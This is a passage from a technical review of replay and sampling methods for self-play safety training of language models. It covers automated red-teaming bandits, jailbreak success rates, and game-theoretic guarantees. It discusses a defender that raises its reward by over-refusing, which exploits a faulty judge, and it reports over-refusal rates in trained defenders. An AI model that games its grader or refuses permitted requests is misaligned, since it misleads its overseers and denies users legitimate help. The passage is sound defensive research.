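Actor-Curator beat PCL on every test, which suggests that estimated improvement is a better target than a 50% success rate. But it scored below uniform sampling on MATH500, and its lead on AIME24 was only two problems out of 30. When Gu and colleagues replaced the utility with the average size of the advantages, performance fell. The curator increased training time by 9% to 19%, depending on the model and type of problem.

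The utility has weaknesses that would matter for jailbreaks. The proof that it is correct on average assumes the updated model is independent of the sampled answers, but the model has just trained on them, so the estimate is probably too high. The utility is also exact only if training on one problem leaves the answers to all others unchanged. In a neural network, replaying one jailbreak may teach the defender to refuse many similar ones, and the utility does not count that benefit.

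Actor-Curator also depends on the judge. Suppose the judge passes the defender on the thriller prompt whenever it refuses to write the scene. The defender can then raise its reward by refusing, and Actor-Curator would count this over-refusal as an improvement. Gu and colleagues say their method is best suited to tasks with verifiable rewards. It can avoid cases where a faulty judge leaves the defender nothing to learn, but not cases where the defender can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

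### The worst-served group

All these measures can neglect a whole category of attack. Suppose a defender faces ten types of attack, nine of which succeed 2% of the time and one 40% of the time. The average ASR is 5.8%. Reducing the nine small rates to zero would improve the average as much as reducing the large one from 40% to 22%. But an attacker who can choose the type of attack would still succeed 40% of the time after the first change, compared with 22% after the second.

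A sampler can instead target the group of cases with the highest loss, as the bandit method DUCB-OGD, discussed later, aims to do. This objective suits safety because it assumes attackers will find the weakest area. Averaging over a group also limits the effect of isolated judging errors. One misgraded prompt in a group of 50 adds only two percentage points to the group's measured failure rate. But if the judge misreads a whole category, such as crime fiction, that category could keep ranking as the worst group indefinitely.

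Training methods can combine this objective with learning progress. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes MT-GRPO, a method for training on several tasks at once. The share of prompts that give no signal varies widely between tasks, so sampling tasks equally doesn't produce equal learning. MT-GRPO adjusts the sampling to correct for this and reweights tasks based on how much they are improving. It substantially raised performance on the worst-performing task.

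### Bandits that look for successful attacks

Attack success is a natural objective for finding a model's weaknesses. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) trained ten attackers, each specialising in one style, such as slang, role play or historical scenarios. A bandit then chose which attacker to use against a target model, and received a reward when the target's answer was unsafe. One version used UCB, and another used ε-greedy, which usually picks the best arm so far but picks one at random 10% of the time.

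Against GPT-4o, the UCB version succeeded on 29.8% of the harmful instructions with one attempt each, compared with 48.2% for Atoxia, a rival method. With ten attempts each, the UCB version succeeded at least once on 93.3% of them and Atoxia on 82.4%. Exploring uses up some early attempts but helps when more are available. These rates are probably too high, because Ziakas and colleagues counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success.

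The bandit contributed less than training the attackers did. Against Llama-3.1-8B, trained attackers with randomly chosen styles succeeded on 55.8% of first attempts, and adding the bandit raised this to 58.7%. With untrained attackers, the bandit raised the rate from 38.5% to 50.9%.

Ziakas and colleagues also suggest using the bandit's choices to diagnose a model's weaknesses. But against GPT-4o, UCB chose historical scenarios most often, while ε-greedy chose slang 45.8% of the time. A developer would need to test the styles equally before concluding that one of them is the model's main weakness.

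*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo et al., 2026) used a bandit with far more options. The system combines one of 50,500 harmful requests with one or more of 13,311 tactics and gives the combination to an attacker model. In each trial, a small neural network scores 500 random combinations, and the system tries the one with the highest score. The scores include randomness, which is larger where the network's predictions are less certain. The system never reuses a successful combination, so the network has to learn which similar combinations might work.

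Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 trials against Llama-3-70B. Random combinations succeeded 8.8% of the time. A version of the bandit that favoured exploration succeeded 15.5% of the time, and one that favoured known successes reached 45.0%. The latter's 4,500 successful attacks used only 1,052 different requests, while the exploratory version's 1,552 successes used 1,321. The exploratory version may therefore be more useful for building a training set than its success rate suggests.

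Red-Bandit learns which styles work, and the neural network in Adaptive Instruction Composition learns which kinds of combination work. Both systems can reuse that knowledge on new prompts, but neither keeps a pool of failures to replay or checks whether a model has learned to resist a particular old prompt.

In Safety Self-Play, attack success and hardness for the defender are the same quantity. Seeking attack success makes sense when the target model is fixed and the task is to find failures, but it has the same problem with misgraded cases. If the judge flags a harmless answer about crime fiction, Adaptive Instruction Composition blocks the combination that produced it but may try many similar ones. Zymet and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may have produced false positives.

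### The case for hardness

A sampler that selects for improvement will stop choosing cases where the defender isn't improving. That can be sensible for maths. Koyluoglu's sampler chose almost no problems that the untrained model had failed in all eight tries, although these made up 34.3% of the collection. But it is dangerous to stop training on a prompt that reliably produces instructions for a serious crime, because an attacker needs only one such prompt.

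In a related argument for their rule, Wang and colleagues say that random replay may spend too much time on common failures with little left to gain and neglect rare, high-risk ones. A rule based on hardness keeps returning to a severe failure even when progress is slow.

A stubborn jailbreak and the thriller prompt both score 5 every time, so both have maximum hardness, no reward spread, no progress and no estimated improvement. Someone has to read the answers to tell them apart. Long-lasting hardness is therefore a useful warning. A developer could send any case that hasn't improved after ten replays to a human reviewer, who would either correct the judge or confirm that the failure is real.

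If the failure is real, more replay of the same kind may not fix it. Generating more answers helps if the defender occasionally succeeds. At a 5% success rate, generating 32 answers instead of eight reduces the chance that they all fail, leaving no training signal, from 66% to 19%. But more answers don't help if the defender never succeeds. For unsolved maths problems, Koyluoglu suggests adding hints or partial solutions. Jailbreaks are easier to fix because a developer can usually write a safe answer and train the defender on it directly.

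Hardness is also only a rough guide to severity. In Safety Self-Play, a complete guide to writing fake reviews and a complete guide to making a nerve agent could both score 5. A developer who wants to prioritize the worst harms needs a separate estimate of harm. Actor-Curator's formula could include one if w reflected the damage an answer might do instead of the problem's share of the evaluation set. A dangerous case with no estimated improvement would still have a priority of zero, so the developer would need to reserve some replays or human attention for it.

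## Why the reward of a stored case changes during training

Hardness, reward spread and learning progress all describe how the current model handles a case, so any update to the model can change them. Only some of these changes result from the sampler's choices. A score can also change while the model stays the same, because each replay draws a new answer at random.

### What a case's hardness depends on

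For a stored attack prompt x, the expected hardness is

h(x; θ) = 1 − Σ π(y | x; θ) × r(x, y), summed over all possible answers y

where θ is the model's current weights, π(y | x; θ) is the probability that the defender gives answer y, and r(x, y) is the defence reward for that answer. If the defender refuses with probability 0.7 and complies fully with probability 0.3, the expected hardness is 0.3. The text of the prompt is the same at every replay. As long as the judge is the same too, only a change in the defender's behaviour can change the hardness.

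The pool in Safety Self-Play records only the latest answer. In this example, it would list the prompt with a hardness of 1, because a refusal would have removed the prompt from the pool.

For a stored goal g, the attacker writes a new prompt each time, and the attacker's expected hardness is

h(g; θ) = 1 − Σ π(x | g; θ) × π(y | x; θ) × (1 − r(x, y)), summed over all prompts x and answers y

Suppose that, for a given goal, the attacker writes a role-play prompt half the time and a technical question the other half. The role-play prompts get an unsafe answer 80% of the time and the technical questions 10%, so attacks on this goal succeed 45% of the time and its hardness is 0.55. If the attacker learns to choose role play 80% of the time, the hardness falls to 0.34, although the defender has not changed. If the defender then learns to resist half of the role-play prompts that used to work,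 the hardness rises to 0.66. A goal's value can therefore move in either direction, and in Safety Self-Play one update can change both the attacker and the defender because they share weights.

Goals are also harder to measure. In the original example, a success rate estimated from eight answers to a single attack prompt has a standard error of 37 percentage points, because it depends mostly on which style the attacker picked. Sampling one answer to each of eight new attack prompts reduces the error to 18 points.

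### Training, transfer and forgetting

Suppose the model takes a small gradient step of size η to reduce the hardness of case j. To a first approximation, the hardness of case i changes by

change in hᵢ ≈ −η × (∇hᵢ · ∇hⱼ)

The gradient ∇hᵢ is the direction in which changing the weights would raise hᵢ fastest, and the dot product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. If i and j are the same case, the dot product is the squared length of the gradient, so training on a case makes it easier. If they are different cases, training on j can make the model better at i, when the dot product is positive, or worse, when it is negative.

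The sampler has the most direct control over a case's own training, since it decides whether to replay the case. But cases respond to replay at very different speeds. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradient of a problem's success rate p as p(1 − p) times the difference between two average directions, one for successful answers and one for failed ones. The change in p depends on the factor p(1 − p) twice, because the factor affects both the size of the training step and how far that step moves p. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which partly cancels this effect and leaves p(1 − p) to the power of 1.5. Other things being equal, training on a prompt that the defender refuses 5% of the time then raises the refusal rate about a twelfth as fast as training on one that it refuses half the time. A very hard case may therefore show little improvement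 for many replays and then improve quickly.

Transfer from other cases can matter as much as direct training. Shen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. Its success rate on 500 test puzzles that were not in the training data rose from 6.5% to 93.4%. A stored jailbreak could likewise become easy for the model without being replayed, and its stored score would then be far too high. Transfer between jailbreaks is probably less even, though, because jailbreaks vary more than puzzles from one generator. For example, two role-play prompts have more in common than a role-play prompt and a request written in cipher.

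The sampler influences transfer by choosing which cases to replay. It doesn't control all of it, because the model also trains on fresh attacks.

Forgetting is harmful transfer that lasts. To measure it, Shen and colleagues split a model's net improvement into two parts:

net improvement = attained gain − unrecovered loss

The attained gain is the rise from a problem's starting success rate to its best one, and the unrecovered loss is the drop from that best rate to the current one, both averaged over problems. In one run on competition maths, a model's success rate rose from 15.5% to 23.1%, a net gain of 7.6 points. The attained gain was 17.2 points and the unrecovered loss was 9.6, so the model had lost more than half of what it had gained.

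Part of the forgetting comes from the order of the training data. Shen and colleagues saved the successful answers from a reinforcement learning run and trained two copies of the starting model to imitate them, one with the answers in their original order and the other with them in random order. On programming problems with a Llama model, the unrecovered loss was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the random one. The original order also led to more loss in the other five combinations of model and task. Reinforcement learning creates an order because the problems a model can learn from change as the model does. A replay rule that follows the model's current failures adds a second source of order, which could make the forgetting worse.

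These losses may not be the same size in safety training, because the two copies were trained by imitation. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found in *Retaining by Doing* that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than imitation across Llama and Qwen models. They traced this to training on the model's own current answers.

The model can also get worse at a case it has apparently mastered. Such a case gives GRPO no signal, while training on other cases keeps changing the weights. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, went back to training problems that a model had once answered correctly on every try. In 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%), at least one new answer was wrong.

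That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Qin and colleagues generated eight answers per problem by default, and a problem with a constant success rate of 97% would produce at least one wrong answer in 22% of such reviews. Their controlled comparison is more convincing. Starting from one saved model, they reviewed the same mastered problems either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. At the same point in training, the model retained more of the problems when the review came early, and the gap grew with the delay. Chance errors would have affected both groups equally.

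The sampler therefore affects forgetting through which cases it replays and how long it leaves the others unreplayed. In Safety Self-Play, most forgetting would happen among evicted cases, which the system no longer tests.

### Changes outside the weights

Adding or evicting a case doesn't change how hard the other cases are, but it does change how long their scores go without an update. Safety Self-Play evicts a case only after replaying it, so the sampler fully controls which cases can be evicted. It controls which cases are added only indirectly, because they come from goals drawn for fresh self-play, and whether an attempt on a goal fails depends on what the model learned from earlier replays.

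Replacing the judge changes r(x, y) and can shift every score at once. The judges that Yu and colleagues compared differed so much that switching from one to another halfway through training could almost quadruple the measured failure rate without any change in the defender. The change in reward doesn't depend on the sampler unless the developer retrains the judge on answers that the replays produced.

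The reward can also change with test conditions such as the maximum answer length. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) treats difficulty as depending on this limit as well as on the problem and the model, because the same maths problems look much harder when the limit cuts answers short. With jailbreaks, a short limit could instead make the model look safer by cutting off an answer before it reaches the harmful part.

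### How far one update can move a case

Some regret theorems rely on a limit to how fast rewards change. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, get one by assuming that the loss is G-Lipschitz in the weights. For the hardness of a stored case, this assumption means that for any two settings of the weights θ and θ′,

|h(θ′) − h(θ)| ≤ G × ‖θ′ − θ‖

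where ‖θ′ − θ‖ is the distance between them. If θ′ is the model after one update, the case's value has changed by at most G times the length of the step. In plain gradient descent the step is η times a gradient, and the Lipschitz assumption limits the gradient's length to G. One update therefore changes the value by at most ηG², and s updates by at most sηG².

For example, if G is 10 and each step has a length of 0.001, no case's reward can change by more than 0.01 per update. A score measured ten updates ago is therefore off by at most 0.1, apart from sampling noise. The limit applies to every case, including those the system has never replayed, whether the change comes from direct training, transfer or forgetting. The developer can slow the drift by lowering the learning rate.

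Nobody knows G in advance. Zang and colleagues say the assumption describes the path that training actually takes, not all possible weights. They point to techniques such as gradient clipping that help keep the loss from changing too fast.

The ηG² version of the limit assumes plain gradient descent, which Zang and colleagues analyse. It doesn't apply to Safety Self-Play, which Wang and colleagues trained with AdamW. AdamW rescales the step for each weight, so a typical weight moves by roughly the learning rate even when its gradient is small. With 7 billion weights and a learning rate of one millionth, the whole step would be about 0.08 long. Hardness can't change by more than 1 in any case, so a limit of G times that length would be informative only if G were below about 12.

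The limit also applies only to expected hardness, and the defender's actual answers can change more abruptly. Suppose the first word of an answer decides whether the defender complies, and an update raises the probability of the complying word from 49% to 51%. If the defender samples its answers, expected hardness rises only slightly, but if it always picks the most likely word, it switches from refusing every time to complying every time. Even with sampling, the score of a single answer can rise from 1 to 5 between two replays.

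Small steps can also add up to a sudden failure. When Shen and colleagues trained a model on maths at learning rates from 6×10⁻⁷ to 6×10⁻⁶, ordinary reinforcement learning collapsed at 3×10⁻⁶ and 6×10⁻⁶. The Lipschitz limit rises in proportion to the learning rate, so it doesn't predict a threshold at which training collapses. It also doesn't account for a change of judge.

### How quickly scores go out of date

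Measurements on maths and reasoning problems suggest that the drift is large enough to matter. *MagicBeanStalk* grouped problems by whether a model never, sometimes or always solved them. Changing only the model moved 32.3% of the problems to another group.

*DARE* (2026) tracked the errors of several methods for estimating difficulty during training, including one that reuses each problem's last measured failure rate. The errors of all the existing methods began to grow after roughly 40 steps. Safety Self-Play also relies on the last result, but it rotates through its pool about every ten steps, which looks frequent enough by this standard. However, a defender may learn to refuse a jailbreak faster than a model learns to solve a type of maths problem.

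Constant retesting would keep the scores current but require more computation. *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* (2026) found that repeated tests with the current model gave the most accurate difficulty estimates but needed roughly 45 to 48 extra hours of computation. Estimates made once, before training, quickly became outdated.

A sampler's choices can also speed up the change that it tracks. The method in *Beyond Normalization* (2026) keeps picking questions of medium difficulty. The average difficulty of its picks rose during training, and the paper's explanation is that questions of medium difficulty tend to become easy as the model improves. The average stayed constant when the system did not adapt its choices.

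Gu and colleagues point out that the value of training on a problem depends on the update method as well as the model. Changing the learning rate halfway through a run could therefore make a stored case more or less useful to replay, even if the defender's answers to it, and so its hardness, stay the same.

### Real change and chance

Suppose a defender answers a prompt unsafely 30% of the time, and training doesn't change that rate. Once the prompt is in the pool, each replay has a 70% chance of producing a safe answer, which removes the prompt. The prompt will last 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43 replays on average. The pool's record will make it look as if the defender soon overcame the failure, although the failure rate is still 30%.

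Requiring ten safe answers in a row is much stricter:

| Chance of an unsafe answer | Chance of passing with one answer | Chance of passing with ten in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 70% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% |
| 5% | 95% | 60% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% |

Even ten answers are too few to reliably distinguish a 5% failure rate from a 1% rate. A strict test also becomes lenient if the system repeats it often enough, because a prompt with a 30% failure rate will eventually pass the ten-answer test, after about 35 attempts on average.

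Entry to the pool is biased in the opposite direction. A prompt enters because the model answered it badly, so its first stored hardness is at least 0.75 even if its true hardness is 0.3. The next answer will usually be better even without training, an effect called regression to the mean.

Shen and colleagues corrected for a similar bias in their estimates of each problem's best past success rate. They split the answers from each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) into two halves, then used one half to choose the best checkpoint and the other to measure its success rate. After this correction, losses on training-set problems still grew for maths but stayed small for programming. A replay system could similarly use one answer to decide whether to store a prompt and a few new ones to estimate its hardness.

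Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, measured how much of the apparent change in difficulty is noise. They listed the maths problems that a small model solved at most 10% of the time, using 32 answers per problem. When they repeated the test on the same model, 80% of the problems on either list appeared on both. For separately trained models, the overlap was 75%, so retesting one model produced about four-fifths as much disagreement as comparing different models. They predicted an overlap of 63% with eight answers per problem, and estimated that an overlap of 90% would take 242 answers.

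They also found that the way a system combines its results affects how much its lists overlap. Pooling 128 answers into one success rate gave an overlap of 88%. Splitting the same number of answers into four blocks, and keeping a problem only if it counted as hard in all four, gave 79%. As the number of blocks grows, the second rule keeps only the problems that the model almost never solves, even if the aim was to find every problem with a success rate below 10%.

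Safety Self-Play uses an extreme version of that second rule, because a case stays in the pool only if the defender fails on it at every replay. Over time the pool would fill with cases where the defender almost always fails, even if the defender never changed. Cases where it fails 20% or 30% of the time would keep dropping out, although an attacker who can try several times could still use them. A prompt that works 30% of the time has an 83% chance of working at least once in five attempts.

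But noisy selection doesn't necessarily ruin training. Chakma and colleagues compared two selection rules, one of which removed 5.0% of the usable training signal and the other 27.6%. The resulting models differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, though the experiment was too small to measure so small a difference reliably.

### What the Safety Self-Play records can show

Wang and colleagues found that both pools grew quickly at first in training, levelled off at about 80 cases each around step 75, and then fluctuated slightly. They also grouped the cases in the defence pool by the stage of training that produced them. As each new stage began, its cases entered the pool and the number from earlier stages fell. By the end, the pool held mostly recent cases and a few hard early ones. Wang and colleagues take this as proof that the model keeps solving old problems while it faces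 new ones.

A defender that learned nothing could produce much the same pattern. Suppose 220 prompts enter the pool early on. The defender fails on 200 of them 30% of the time and on the other 20 prompts 90% of the time. After three replays each, about 5 of the first group and 15 of the second would remain. More than 90% of the early prompts would be gone, and most of those left would be hard ones.

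The stable pool size means that cases were arriving and leaving at about the same rate, but that rate could be high or low. The average stay in a stable pool equals the pool's size divided by the number of arrivals per step. In a pool of 80, a case would stay for 20 steps on average with four arrivals per step, and for 80 steps with one. Wang and colleagues report the size of the pools but not the number of arrivals, so we can't tell from the plateau whether failures were becoming rarer.

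Wang and colleagues also plot the average rewards of the two roles. Without a pool, the curves mirror each other and swing around 0.5, which they attribute to a cycle of catastrophic forgetting. But two evenly matched roles could produce such swings without any forgetting. To detect forgetting, they would have had to test later versions of the model on specific old prompts.

With a pool, the attacker's and defender's average rewards both rise overall. One role's gain on an answer is the other's loss, so both averages can rise only if they cover different answers, which replays would make possible. Suppose each role earns 0.5 on fresh attacks, while the attacker earns 0.6 on replayed goals and the defender earns 0.7 on replayed prompts. If half of each role's cases are replays, the attacker averages 0.55 and the defender 0.6. Part of the rise could therefore come from which cases are replayed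 rather than from both roles improving.

The defender did improve, since far fewer attacks succeeded against the finished model than against the original, but it is unclear how many evictions reflect that improvement. A developer could find out by saving the model at regular intervals and picking 100 evicted prompts. For each prompt, the versions of the model from when it was stored and when it was evicted would each write 20 new answers. If both versions had failure rates around 30%, each average would have a standard error of about one percentage point, small enough to distinguish learning from chance variation in the answers.

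## When the model in training also writes the attacks

Because one model plays both roles in Safety Self-Play, an update meant to improve its answers can also change the attacks it writes. The failure pool then receives different prompts.

When the model in training also writes the attacks, a falling attack success rate is hard to interpret. Suppose 40% of fresh attacks succeed at step 50 and 10% at step 200. The defender may have become safer, or the attacker may have become worse at writing attacks. Either way, fewer new failures enter the defence pool. A developer can tell the difference by saving the model at both steps and running the later attacker against the earlier defender. If at least 40% of the attacks still succeed, the attacker has not weakened and the defender has become safer.

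Stored prompts don't change as the attacker and defender do. A prompt from step 50 reflects what the attacker could write at that point and what worked on the defender then. Replaying it is a good test of whether an old weakness has come back, since the current attacker may no longer write anything like it. But even if the defender now refuses the prompt, a small rewording might still get through. Replaying the goal instead has the current attacker write a new prompt for it, but this produces an up-to-date attack only if that attacker is competent.

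The two roles also share the same knowledge gaps. If the model rarely attacks in Zulu, its defender gets little practice with harmful requests in Zulu, and a human attacker could exploit that. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the variety of the attacks depends on the starting goals and the base model's creativity. However, a model may be unusually good at guessing what would persuade a copy of itself.

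### Self-RedTeam and its guarantee

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe Self-RedTeam, an earlier system in which one model plays both attacker and defender, with no failure pool. The attacker rewrites seed prompts, disguising the intent of harmful ones and making harmless ones look suspicious. The defender answers, and a classifier called WildGuard labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused. The defender is rewarded for harmless answers, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones. The attacker's reward is the opposite, plus a bonus if its rewrite keeps the seed's harmful or harmless intent.

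The paper includes a theorem about a simpler version of this game. An unsafe answer earns the defender −1, a safe answer earns 0 or more, and a refusal earns exactly 0. The attacker again earns the opposite. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. By the theorem, the defender then gives every possible prompt an answer that the model assigning the rewards classifies as safe.

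To prove this, suppose that at an equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time, which would hold the defender to −1. Since the attacker has no better option at an equilibrium, the defender must already be averaging −1. But the defender could get 0 by refusing everything, so the pair of strategies is not an equilibrium.

In a talk about this work, *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques argues that the game at least points towards a provably safe model. Once the defender has fixed a weakness, the attacker has to look for another, so in time it should cover the whole space of attacks.

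The theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues accept that this may be difficult in practice. They trained for 300 steps, so the model saw only a tiny fraction of possible prompts.

The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt. If the defender samples its answers, the same argument shows only that its average reward on each prompt is at least 0. Suppose a helpful, safe answer earns 0.5 and an unsafe one earns −1. A defender that gives the safe answer 70% of the time and the unsafe one 30% of the time averages 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05, so the attacker may have no reason to send that prompt and the equilibrium can still hold. The guarantee is stronger for prompts on which no safe answer earns more than a refusal, because any chance of an unsafe answer then makes the average negative.

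In experiments by Liu and colleagues, self-written attacks were generally better training material than a fixed set. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose safety training had been removed. They trained one copy by self-play and another on attacks collected in advance, and gave both extra training on ordinary conversations. On WildJailbreak, a public set of disguised harmful requests, attacks succeeded 24.0% of the time against the self-play model and 43.2% against the model trained on collected attacks. The gap was smaller when they started from the standard Llama model (19.2% against 26.3%). On a set of well-known "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, the self-play version of the standard model did slightly worse than the version trained on collected attacks (21.3% against 20.3%).

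Self-play also made the models more resistant to multi-turn attacks, although the training included no multi-turn conversations. On 50 harmful requests, the success rate of these attacks fell from 76% to 42% for the standard Llama model, but only from 88% to 80% for Qwen2.5-7B.

### One model, two opposite rewards

The theorem assumes two players that can change their strategies separately. Safety Self-Play has one set of weights, θ, and its two rewards always add up to 1. Wang and colleagues write the objective for fresh self-play as the expected value of

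λ × attack reward + defence reward

where λ sets the relative importance of the attacker. Let D(θ) be the expected defence reward. The expected attack reward is then 1 − D(θ), so the objective is

J(θ) = λ × (1 − D(θ)) + D(θ) = λ + (1 − λ) × D(θ)

If λ is 1, the objective equals 1 for every model. A model that refuses every attack scores the same as one that complies with every attack, so the objective gives no training signal. If λ is 0.5, the objective is 0.5 + 0.5 × D(θ). This is highest when the model's defence is perfect, and the model can also raise it by writing attacks that fail. If λ is 2, the objective is 2 − D(θ), which is highest when the model complies with every attack. Wang and colleagues do not report the value they used.

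Self-play can still work, because training doesn't have to follow the gradient of this sum. It can apply each reward only to the tokens (the pieces of text) that the role in question wrote. To see the difference, let D(α, δ) be the expected defence reward when a model with weights α writes the attacks and a model with weights δ answers them. In self-play both are equal to θ, but the gradients with respect to α and δ are different. The role-by-role update moves the weights in the direction

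∂D/∂δ − λ × ∂D/∂α

The first term makes safe answers more likely, given the attacks as written. The second makes successful attacks more likely, given how the defender answers. When λ is 1, the gradient of the literal objective is zero, but this update is generally nonzero.

In the earlier example, the attacker posed as a security auditor and the defender's answer scored 5. The attacker's tokens get a reward of 1 and the defender's tokens get 0. After the update, the model is more likely to write such a prompt when instructed to attack, and less likely to comply when it receives one. These changes are compatible because they concern different text in different contexts. The paper's algorithm uses both rewards in the update but doesn't specify which tokens each one applies to.

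Self-RedTeam calculates advantages separately for each role, which Liu and colleagues found particularly important. An example suggests why. If 80% of attacks fail and rewards are 0 or 1, the defender averages 0.8 and the attacker 0.2. A safe answer then scores 0.5 above the joint average of 0.5 and a failed attack 0.5 below it, so both look exceptional even though they are the usual outcomes. With separate averages, each differs from its role's average by only 0.2.

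Replay partly avoids the cancellation. The text of a stored attack prompt is fixed, so there is no attacker to train, and the objective for that prompt is just the defence reward. Its gradient points towards safer answers whatever the value of λ. The system replays a stored goal, by contrast, to improve the attacker. Following the full gradient of the attack reward would also teach the defender to comply, so the reward has to apply only to the attacker's tokens.

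### Does learning to defend spoil the attacker?

Even with separate rewards, both roles change the same weights. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that this weakens the attacker. When an attack fails, the update makes the model less likely to write it again, so the model learns to avoid prompts it already handles. When an attack succeeds, the update pushes the model both to repeat the attack and to remove the weakness that let it succeed. These changes can conflict, leaving the model mediocre in both roles. They call this "self-consistency" because the attacks and defences become consistent with each other and the attacker stops putting pressure on the defender.

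The first half of the argument proves little, because any competent attacker stops using prompts that fail, whether or not it shares weights with its target.

The mathematics has a similar problem. La Malfa and colleagues define the attacker's objective as the negative of the defender's, then calculate how a step that improves the defender affects the attacker. Under that definition, a small enough step always lowers the attacker's objective. But the same is true when the attacker and defender are separate models, since a better defender is harder for any attacker to beat.

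A better test is whether training the defender changes how well the model attacks some other, fixed defender. In the notation above, if the fixed defender is a copy of the current model, a defence step of size η changes the attacker's success rate by approximately

−η × (∂D/∂α · ∂D/∂δ)

This is zero if the two roles have separate weights. If they share weights, it can be positive or negative, and the algebra doesn't determine which. Training a model to recognise disguised requests may also teach it to disguise them, or it may make the model so reluctant to write about harmful subjects that it stops writing attacks.

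Liu and colleagues saw the second effect in one of eight trained models. After about 200 steps, its attacker began refusing to write attacks, though in fewer than 10% of cases. They suggest the shared weights may be responsible, and they describe the refusals as a safety feature because they make the finished model harder to misuse. During training, though, the refusals reduce the supply of attacks. In Safety Self-Play, a refusal passed on as an attack would probably get a harmless answer. The defender would then earn full reward for an easy task, and the goal would enter the attack pool as a failure for the attacker.

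### A defender that always refuses

La Malfa and colleagues also object that the theorem allows a useless defender. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts for which no safe answer earns more than 0. A defender that refuses everything gets 0 and cannot improve on that. The attacker can't do any better either, because a refusal to any prompt earns 0. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

An ideal defender, which refuses harmful requests and helps with everything else, is also in equilibrium with this attacker. The two defenders differ only on harmless prompts, which the attacker never sends, so they earn the same reward.

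This is a fair criticism of the theorem, but Self-RedTeam's actual training includes harmless seeds and penalises the defender for refusing them. The penalty doesn't always prevent these refusals. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning that both roles normally write before they act, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 53.6% to 6.2%, but the model's compliance with harmless prompts that resembled attacks also fell, from 91.8% to 47.0%.

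Safety Self-Play has less protection against over-refusal, because all its training goals are harmful and a model that always refused would earn the maximum defence reward. The three finished models that Wang and colleagues report didn't always refuse, but they did refuse about a quarter of the safe prompts in an over-refusal test.

### Separate adapters

La Malfa and colleagues built Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play to stop the attacker and defender roles from interfering with each other. It freezes the base model and gives each role its own adapter, a set of extra weights that modifies the frozen ones and is about 1% to 3% of the model's size. Training one role changes only that role's adapter, though the defender still depends on the attacker for its training prompts.

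The separate attackers were stronger. La Malfa and colleagues gave each attacker 100 harmful requests to disguise and sent the disguised versions to the original Qwen model of the same size.

| | Shared weights (Self-RedTeam) | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the original 3B model | 18% | 35% |
| Attacks on the original 7B model | 9% | 24% |
| Attacks on the other method's 3B defender | 6% | 17% |
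| Attacks on the other method's 7B defender | 6% | 18% |

The first two rows compare the attackers more clearly because both faced the same defender. In the last two rows, each method's attacker faced the other method's defender, so a high figure could mean a strong attacker or a weak defender.

Part of the gap at 3B comes from the shared attacker failing at the basic task. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to analyse the prompts and found that this attacker often wrote advice on how to improve a prompt instead of a finished prompt. This was much less common at 7B, where the shared attacker's prompts tended to be too short or too obvious.

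A stronger attacker is useful only if it produces a safer defender. The table below gives the attack success rate (ASR) against each defender, so lower is better.

| Test | 3B shared | 3B separate | 7B shared | 7B separate | 14B shared | 14B separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 23.4% | 12.2% | 17.8% | 16.9% | 11.6% | 13.1% |
| WildJailbreak | 88.5% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 75.6% | 66.1% | 70.6% |
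| Do Anything Now | 60.3% | 32.0% | 42.3% | 38.3% | 46.7% | 44.6% |
| HarmBench | 15.6% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 15.6% | 5.6% | 9.3% |

Separate adapters were clearly better at 3B. The methods performed similarly at 7B, and the shared model did better on three of the four tests at 14B. If shared weights made self-play fail in the way the theory predicts, larger models should have the same problem, unless something else explains the difference.

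The experiment also changed both whether the two roles share weights and whether training uses adapters. Self-RedTeam trains all the model's weights, while adapter training leaves the original weights unchanged. This could explain why the 3B model with adapters kept its score on general reasoning tests (73.8%, compared with 74.5% for the original model) while the shared model fell to 67.1%. Training a single adapter for both roles would have separated the effects of sharing and using adapters.

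One 7B run with larger adapters worked well at step 50 but had collapsed by step 100. At that point, every WildJailbreak attack succeeded, and the model complied with only 3.2% of harmless prompts in another test.

The shared models in this comparison may also be unusually weak. For Qwen2.5-7B after self-play, Liu and colleagues report an ASR of 33.4% on WildJailbreak and 5.0% on Do Anything Now, far below the 72.6% and 42.3% in the table. The two groups got similar WildJailbreak results for the original model (86.4% and 89.7%), so testing differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The 33.4% is also less than half the rate for the 7B defender with separate adapters.

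### The opposite result in Safety Self-Play

Wang and colleagues also tested splitting the attacker and defender into two complete models that trained against each other, and found that this made the defender worse. The table gives the average ASR over six kinds of attack.

| Base model | Two separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.9% | 2.1% |
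| Mistral-3-8B | 8.0% | 5.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 11.3% | 6.5% |

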